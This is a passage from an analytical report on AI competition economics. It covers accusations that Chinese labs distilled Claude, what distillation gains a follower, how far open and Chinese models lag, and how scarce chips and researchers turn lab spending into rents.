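| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
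| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These figures do not measure how much the companies' models improved. They also include more than training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures also do not show how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole. The article reports that U.S. agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory of 8 September.

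The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in mid-July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and officials claimed that it had distilled models including Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before K3 and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's progress to original changes in its architecture, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Moonshot says the changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2.

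OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at first said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, criticised Moonshot's K3 model but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. But at the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

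The timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5, but it does not rule out distillation from older models. Anthropic's evidence mainly concerns its Opus models, and its February accusation predates K3 by five months. K3 could therefore have an original architecture and still contain some knowledge from Claude.

Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment on an earlier version of Anthropic's accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accuses. He sees the claims as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. China's commerce ministry called the accusations over K3 baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers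 Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). In September the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Whether distillation took place and whether it amounts to theft are separate questions. Several researchers whom Shen quotes objected to the word "theft" because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else can, and its account is detailed enough that large distillation campaigns against Claude probably took place. But it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, so its claims about how much the campaigns mattered are less reliable.

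### How much capability distillation transfers

The benefit of training on another model's output depends on how much the student model already knows. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the written reasoning of commercial models. The small model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to 3 percent. On MATH, a harder test, training on the reasoning raised the score to between 12 and 16 percent, little better than the 11 percent from questions and answers alone.

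In *DistillGuard* (2026), a more capable student, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, did not improve. It scored 68.4 percent on a set of mathematics problems before learning from a larger Qwen model and 67.8 percent afterwards. The teacher and student shared much of their original training, so the teacher may have had little to add. Neither experiment tests what a frontier laboratory could gain by combining millions of outputs with its own further training.

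Epoch AI looked at larger cases, including smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. On a science test, these matched the scores of models trained with several times as much compute, and on MATH they matched models trained with hundreds of times as much or more. The gain varies too much between tests for any single one to be a good guide. The open model Olmo 3 used a sixth as much training data as comparable open models and beat them, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a developer match models trained with several times as much compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times as much.

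Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, compute has an exponent of 0.6, and everything else is equal. The follower's chance of winning is then 20 percent. If distillation makes its compute three times as productive, its chance rises to 33 percent. This is a large gain, but it closes less than half of the gap to an even contest.

Two developers who have used distillation give reasons to expect it to have a smaller effect on the best models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that distilled examples mostly serve as a starting point, and that the large improvements come later from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks with checkable answers. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils because a model's outputs are much cheaper than work by human experts. On this account, distillation is mainly a cheap source of data, and a company that lost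 it could pay specialists instead.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, likewise describes the extensive filtering and reinforcement learning needed to turn copied examples into a competitive model. Distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little experience, such as advanced physics. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert thinks distillation's effect on final performance is shrinking as laboratories use more reinforcement learning.

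Anthropic disagrees. It reports from its own research that distillation considerably improves coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but it does not publish the size of the gains. The two views are partly compatible. Even if most of the final performance comes from later training, a good starting point can save months of work, which matters in a race.

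Cutting off distillation would probably not remove a follower from the contest. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies that have data from their own products. If so, a crackdown could weaken Moonshot, an independent laboratory, more than Alibaba, even though Anthropic attributes far more distillation exchanges to Alibaba.

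### How long followers take to catch up

How long a follower takes to match a leader depends on which models and tests are compared. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch AI capabilities index. Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the same index since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

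*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models have a longer lag on those whose questions are not public. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 to two to four months for recent models.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
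| Open-weight behind closed models, Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that followers have partly trained for the public ones. Distillation may contribute, since it works best on narrow, well-defined tasks. All the figures compare released models, and the lag would be longer if measured against the best models inside companies. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public.

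A short lag does not prove copying. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and Mertens and colleagues estimate a 7.5-fold shared gain, or about 3.6-fold a year. Together, these increase the leader's effective compute about 16-fold a year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would therefore be about seven months behind, the same as the average Chinese lag. If its methods were also a year out of date, it would be about 12 months behind.

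This rough calculation suggests that good methods reach Chinese laboratories quickly. It does not show whether they arrive through publications, staff or distillation, or whether the laboratories discover them independently, because Mertens and colleagues' shared gain includes all four. In the same calculation, slightly more than half of the follower's progress towards the leader's earlier level comes from larger training runs, which better chips and bigger budgets make possible without any leak.

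Models that a leader withholds are a better test of whether followers catch up through distillation. If followers match them as quickly as they match public models, distillation of those models cannot be the reason. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, yet, as Ruberry notes, it has also warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos in hacking ability. This may not be evidence of independent discovery, because Anthropic also accuses Z.ai of distilling the cyber skills of another American company's leading model. A clearer test would need a withheld capability that no public model had.

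### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Secrecy preserves a leader's incentive to look for new methods. Ball made a version of this argument against K3, saying that open-weight models slow AI down because they reduce what companies can earn from frontier models. This slowdown corresponds to the fall in research spending from $12.5 billion to about $8 billion in the contest model. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see it as a benefit, although developers may put more of their money into compute.

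Secrecy can also limit misuse. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread dangerous capabilities beyond any government's control. This argument supports guarding the weights and outputs of dangerous models more than it supports hiding research on, say, cheaper training.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson has proposed a law that would let American companies freely collect data to train models but would not let them forbid others from distilling those models (Willison, 2026). The proposal addresses the complaint that AI companies train on other people's work without permission and then object when competitors train on theirs. It would also end an odd asymmetry that Sequoia Capital describes, in which an American laboratory may learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude. However, leaders could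 respond by releasing fewer of their best models, which would deny access to customers as well as competitors.

Commey asks whom secrecy delays. Well-funded attackers may have routes to a similar capability that are unavailable to the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. In the model's baseline, Commey assumes, rather than estimates, that finding a substitute takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. On those assumptions, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack the capability after a year, so publishing the AI model immediately would expand access more among defenders.

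Commey points out that this is not enough to justify publication, because publication also helps opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute, and one successful attack may do more damage than many defenders can prevent. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. One of them gives selected defenders a head start before the public release, which works only if they can put protections in place before attackers obtain the model some other way. Timing matters because a company that keeps weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

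## Scarce inputs and who is paid

A rival can copy a published method for almost nothing, but it has to pay for chips and researchers. Higher spending speeds up research if it brings more of them into use, but if it only raises their price, the extra money goes to chip suppliers and researchers. Contest theory has mostly assumed the first case. Posner (1975), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, argued that when firms compete for a monopoly, the expected monopoly profit becomes a cost to society, because the firms use up resources worth about that much trying to win it.

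Posner's 1974 working paper of the same title sets out two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that anyone can compete for the monopoly, so nobody expects to profit from trying. If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The second is that costs are constant, meaning that firms can hire more lawyers and lobbyists at the same price. Supply is then perfectly elastic, and suppliers earn no economic rent, only what they could have earned elsewhere. The firms' spending therefore equals the value of the other work that society gives up.

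Posner saw little reason to think that obtaining monopolies requires resources whose long-run supply is inelastic. But he notes in a footnote to the working paper that, with rising costs, the cost to society is smaller than the firms' spending, and the difference is rent to the suppliers of specialised resources. AI chips and experienced AI researchers are specialised, so the footnote describes AI better than the main argument does.

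### When the number of researchers is fixed

Suppose two identical laboratories compete for a prize of $200 billion in a Cobb-Douglas contest, and talent has an exponent of 0.3. Only 10,000 researchers can do the work, and each would do it for $400,000. By the formula for that contest, each laboratory spends 0.3 × 1/4 × $200 billion, or $15 billion, on talent.

At $400,000 each, the combined $30 billion would pay for 75,000 researchers. Since there are only 10,000, the laboratories bid pay up to $3 million each. The researchers would have worked for $4 billion in total, so the other $26 billion is economic rent. If the prize doubles, pay doubles to $6 million, and the same 10,000 people do the same research.

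The laboratories lose nothing from this scarcity, because each spends $15 billion on talent and wins half the time whether it employs 5,000 researchers or 37,500. Society gives up other work worth $4 billion, or 2 percent of the prize, while the laboratories' combined spending on talent is 15 percent.

Higher pay usually attracts more researchers. The elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1 percent. The table keeps the prize at $200 billion and assumes that 10,000 researchers would work for $400,000 each.

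| Elasticity of supply | Pay | Researchers | Rent | Extra researchers if the prize doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 million | 10,000 | $26 billion | 0% |
| 0.5 | $1.5 million | 19,600 | $17 billion | 26% |
| 1 | $1.1 million | 27,400 | $13 billion | 41% |
| 3 | $0.66 million | 45,300 | $6.5 billion | 68% |
| Unlimited | $0.4 million | 75,000 | 0 | 100% |

The leading laboratories have grown their staffs quickly and could hire from universities and other companies, so it is too extreme to assume that their supply of talent is completely fixed. That assumption better describes the supply of people who have already run very large training projects, at least over a year or two.

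The example's pay is also far above the estimated $350,000 that junior researchers earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its $15 billion per laboratory is about five times what Anthropic spent in 2025 on everything except compute. The example therefore overstates at least one of the prize the laboratories expected ($200 billion), the exponent on talent, and the tightness of supply.

### What happened when governments paid for research

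If a government paid half of every researcher's salary in the fixed-supply example, the laboratories would still spend $30 billion and the government would add $30 billion. Each researcher's pay would rise to $6 million, and research would not increase.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found a milder version of this in the United States. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the supply of qualified people responds little to pay. A significant part of additional federal funding therefore went into higher wages, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well such funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, a programme credited with 10 percent more research produced about 7 or 8 percent more.

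The pattern across professions supports this explanation. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A general economic boom would probably have raised pay in both groups.

Federal research funding can hurt private laboratories that receive none of it, because they have to match the higher salaries it causes. Goolsbee infers that the funding directly crowds out private research in this way. The same could happen to universities and smaller AI companies when the largest laboratories raise their budgets.

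These results come from whole professions in the twentieth century, so they are only a rough guide to AI. The pool of frontier researchers is much smaller, which makes supply less elastic, but programmers and physicists can move into AI more easily than journalists can become aeronautical engineers.

Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2000) criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. In the table, a training subsidy would raise the number of researchers directly, whereas a hiring subsidy mostly raises pay when the elasticity is low.

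*Investment Subsidies and Wages in Capital Goods Industries* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that much of the benefit of investment subsidies also goes to the suppliers of capital goods and their employees. A tax break for data centres could likewise go partly to chip makers while chips are in short supply.

### Hiring to keep researchers from a rival

The calculation so far assumes that laboratories are price-takers, each treating the going salary as given and ignoring where a researcher will work if it does not hire them. This is implausible with two laboratories and a fixed pool of researchers, because any researcher one laboratory turns down goes to its rival.

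*Rent-Seeking with Scarce Talent* (Dakhlia and Pecorino, 2004) drops this assumption. In its example, two engineering firms compete to design an undersea tunnel, and only four engineers in the world are qualified. Each engineer would work for $100,000. The project is worth $1 million to one firm and $500,000 to the other, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the engineers hired.

If the firms ignored scarcity, the first would hire two engineers and the second would hire one, leaving one of the four engineers without work on the project. The first firm would expect to earn $467,000. But by offering each engineer slightly more than $100,000, it could hire all four, win for certain and earn almost $600,000. The second firm is willing to pay up to $125,000 per engineer to prevent this, so the first has to offer just above $125,000 and earns about $500,000.

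The rival with the larger prize generally hires everyone, however small the difference between the prizes. This happens even when there are more than enough people for both sides' ordinary needs. In Dakhlia and Pecorino's model, talent stops being scarce only when there is at least 50 percent more of it than the rivals would employ if neither hired people to keep them from the other.

If two AI laboratories compete for a prize worth $200 billion to the first and $180 billion to the second, and talent is the only input, the model predicts that the first hires all 10,000 researchers at just over $18 million each. It is then certain to win and keeps about $20 billion, while the researchers receive about $180 billion. If the prize were worth $200 billion to both, each researcher would be paid $20 million, and together they would receive the whole prize. In that equal-prize contest, laboratories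 that took pay as given would pay $10 million per researcher.

No AI laboratory has hired all the leading researchers. Dakhlia and Pecorino give some reasons why one employer may not hire all the stars, such as people's preferences about where to live and a star's reluctance to join a team that already has a better player in the same position. Some employers do, however, hire people partly to keep them from working for rivals. Dakhlia and Pecorino cite Dana Corp., an American company that paid a takeover law firm an annual retainer partly to keep it from working for others, although the firm did little or nothing for Dana in most years.

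A single hire can also have denial value even when nobody corners the market. *Bidding for talent in sport* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2018) models two clubs that make offers to individual players. A club that outbids its rival for a player gains the player's talent and avoids facing it. In the original laboratory example, with talent split evenly and an exponent of 0.3, one more researcher is worth $3 million for their own work and another $3 million because the rival loses them.

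That $6 million is what a laboratory would be willing to pay for one more researcher, not a prediction of pay. Burguet and Sákovics assume that poaching becomes less valuable as a club acquires more talent. This cannot hold when two identical laboratories compete for a fixed prize. When one laboratory moves from 40 to 41 percent of the researchers, its rival falls from 60 to 59 percent, and the first laboratory's chance of winning rises by as much as the rival's falls. Moving from 40 to 41 percent is therefore worth as much as moving from 59 to 60 percent.

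An even split of researchers is unstable because either laboratory would gain by hiring the other's staff. Hiring the rival's 5,000 researchers at $6 million each would cost $30 billion, but under the Cobb-Douglas formula it would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, which is worth $100 billion. Sports clubs have less reason to hire all of a rival's players because fans may pay more to watch an even league. An AI laboratory that could earn money from coming second would be harder to drive out, and it would have less reason to compete for every researcher.

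Denying a researcher to a rival matters less when there are more rivals. If *n* equal laboratories compete and the researcher would otherwise work for one of the others, denial increases the value of hiring the researcher by a fraction 1/(*n* − 1) of the value of the researcher's own work. That is 100 percent with two laboratories but 25 percent with five, because the other three rivals get most of the benefit of weakening one.

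The same motive applies to other inputs. In *Competitive foreclosure*, Burguet and Sákovics (2017) find that firms trying to keep inputs from competitors pay higher prices and acquire more in total than price-taking firms would. If supply can expand, these efforts may therefore increase real research as well as rents. Scarcity can also lead identical firms to buy different amounts. In a preliminary paper, Nocke and White (2005) find that one firm buys too much of a scarce input and uses it inefficiently, while smaller rivals buy little and earn high rates of profit.

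### Competing by budget, quantity or price

The rivals' spending also depends on what each commits to. *Markets for Influence* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2009) treats a contest as a market in which a few buyers compete for influence, such as votes, and the price rises in proportion to the total they buy. The paper compares three versions, and the table applies its formulas to two equal rivals with a prize of $200 billion.

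| What each rival chooses | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Quantity of influence | $67 billion |
| Spending, as in Tullock's contest | $100 billion |
| Price per unit | $200 billion |

Rivals compete hardest when they choose prices, because a slightly higher offer attracts every seller. When they choose quantities, they buy less because they know that buying more raises the price of everything they buy. With this model's supply curve, half of the spending is rent in all three cases.

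Bidding for a particular researcher resembles price competition, since the researcher can show one employer's offer to another and ask for more. Ordering a fixed number of chips is closer to quantity competition. This may be one reason to expect fiercer bidding for a few well-known people than for ordinary hardware, although chip makers have other ways to raise prices.

### What chip and memory makers earned in 2026

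Sellers of AI hardware kept much of what their customers spent in 2026 as profit. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Of each dollar its customers paid, about 25 cents covered the cost of the products, 8 cents covered research and other operating expenses, and the remaining 67 cents was operating profit.

SK hynix, the South Korean company that makes much of the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, kept even more of its revenue. Its operating margin reached 80 percent in the third quarter, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (Xinhua, 2026) gives growth rates for comparison with the previous year. Operating costs in the table are revenue minus operating profit.

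| | Growth in revenue | Growth in operating costs | Margin a year earlier | Margin in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 103% | 82% | 63% | 67% |
| SK hynix | 328% | 63% | 47% | 80% |

Together the two companies made about $140 billion in operating profit in one quarter, roughly four times what OpenAI spent in all of 2025. Not all of that profit came from AI laboratories, since both have many other customers.

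SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, while its costs rose by less than two thirds. Most of the additional revenue therefore came from higher prices or more profitable products, not from more labour and materials. Output may have grown faster than costs, because newer manufacturing methods produce more memory from the same resources. Nvidia's costs grew almost as fast as its revenue, so a much larger share of its growth was probably real. But those costs include more expensive memory, so their 82 percent rise overstates the growth in real inputs.

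These profits make up a large part of a data centre's cost. If Nvidia received all of the roughly $30 billion spent on computing hardware for a gigawatt site, its operating profit would be about $20 billion. The true figure is lower because other companies supply some of the equipment.

Electricity companies receive much less. In the earlier estimate for Horinger, electricity was less than a tenth of the cost of compute. The scarce part is a finished grid connection, not fuel or power, so a large share of any scarcity rent from power should go to owners of sites that already have a connection.

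### Scarcity, market power and skill

A high price can have several causes, with different consequences for research. Scarcity rent arises when supply cannot grow, so the price rises until demand falls to match it. A monopoly markup arises when a seller could profitably supply more at a lower price but earns more by restricting supply. A payment for skill reflects how much more work one person can do than another.

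SK hynix's margin rose from 47 to 80 percent in a year when demand exceeded supply, which is consistent with scarcity rent. Nvidia's margin hardly changed while its revenue doubled, which suggests a lasting markup based on better chips, established software and few good alternatives. The two are hard to separate, because Nvidia may also be short of manufacturing capacity, and memory makers have little reason to add capacity so quickly that prices collapse. Operating profit also includes the return on the past research and factories needed to make the chips.

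Pay per unit of talent is the useful measure for researchers. Burguet and Sákovics show that, by this measure, their result of equal pay for equal players largely extends to players of different ability. In the example with 10,000 researchers, someone who does the work of three average researchers would therefore earn $9 million. If that person, like an average researcher, would have worked for $400,000, then $8.6 million of the salary is rent. Greater skill accounts for $6 million of that rent, and the other $2.6 million is the rent an average researcher also earns.

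The effect of lowering a high price depends on why it is high. In the fixed-supply example, capping average pay at $1 million would save the laboratories $20 billion without reducing research, though they would need another way to decide who works where. Making a monopolist charge less for chips could increase the number produced, but if factories are already full, it would only lengthen the queue.

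Some laboratories would welcome limits on pay. Dakhlia and Pecorino find that two rivals with similar prizes can both do worse by bidding for all the available talent than by hiring normally, if there is enough talent for both sides' ordinary needs. They suggest this could explain salary caps in sport. Their comparison leaves out the players, who lose from such a cap. American antitrust law also generally forbids employers from agreeing on pay among themselves.

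### How long shortages last

High prices encourage new supply, but how soon it arrives depends on the input. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 because advanced memory is becoming harder to make and new factories take time to build (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*). The company plans to bring one factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 and expects to invest much more in 2027 as another opens. It also has an interest in persuading customers that the shortage will last, since worried customers sign long contracts.

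Fourteen large customers have already signed agreements that cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years and keep prices within an agreed range. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, sees the memory industry moving, for now, from its usual cycle of boom and bust to a business based on contracts and limited by supply.

Such contracts make it safer to build a factory, because a later fall in demand hurts the manufacturer less. They also leave less capacity for everyone else, so a laboratory without a contract has to compete for what remains, even if its need is greater than that of the customers with contracts. Nvidia is securing supply on a similar scale. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenance $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These orders give suppliers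 a reason to expand, but they may also deny capacity to competing chip designers, whether or not Nvidia intends this.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter. On the forecast revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. The drop could reflect a shift of profit from Nvidia to its memory suppliers, or the cost of introducing a new generation of chips.

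A monopoly markup attracts competitors as well as new factories. A developer that could make equally good chips at Nvidia's cost would save about $20 billion on each gigawatt of compute, which would otherwise cost $44 billion. Its compute would then cost a little over half as much as its rival's. In a Cobb-Douglas contest with equal weights and r = 1, this saving would raise the developer's chance of winning from 50 to about 58 percent. In practice the developer would save less, because it would spread the cost of designing the chips over far fewer of them than Nvidia does.

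New researchers take years to train, although people from neighbouring fields can learn faster. High pay can also lead people to put more effort into getting research jobs than that effort is worth to society. Posner similarly argues that although a bribe is only a transfer, the prospect of receiving bribes leads people to spend real resources on becoming officials. If 100,000 people competed for the 10,000 research jobs in the fixed-supply example, and each gave up $260,000 worth of time to improve their chances, they would together give up $26 billion, as much as the whole rent. Unlike campaigning for office, however, studying for these jobs would produce some useful skills.

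AI systems that do research are another source of research labor. Once a laboratory can buy equivalent work from an AI system, it has no reason to pay a person more than the AI system's price for the same task. Rent on such tasks would shift from researchers to the owners of chips, while people who do work that AI cannot do could earn even more.

### Dollars and real effort

Spending becomes a poor measure of research effort when input prices change. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget and still divides it equally between compute and staff, while the price of compute falls by 30 percent and salaries rise by 60 percent. The laboratory gets 2.9 times as much compute but only 1.25 times as many researchers. If the inputs start with equal weights, the change in its composite effort depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them.

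| σ | Increase in budget | Increase in composite effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.25 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

Spending overstates the growth in effort most when the inputs are complements, because cheap compute cannot make up for expensive researchers. Spending can also understate that growth. If salaries had stayed the same, effort would have risen by more than the budget at every value of σ.

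Counting chips by their computing power and staff by number avoids part of this problem, though a headcount treats a new graduate and an experienced researcher as equal. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. Because DeepSeek pays junior researchers much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, it could hire roughly two to three times as many with the same staff budget. With a talent exponent of 0.3 and everything else equal, DeepSeek would then have a 55 to 58 percent chance of winning. This advantage is real if American pay is higher only because more laboratories bid for the same people, but it shrinks or disappears if the higher pay buys better researchers.
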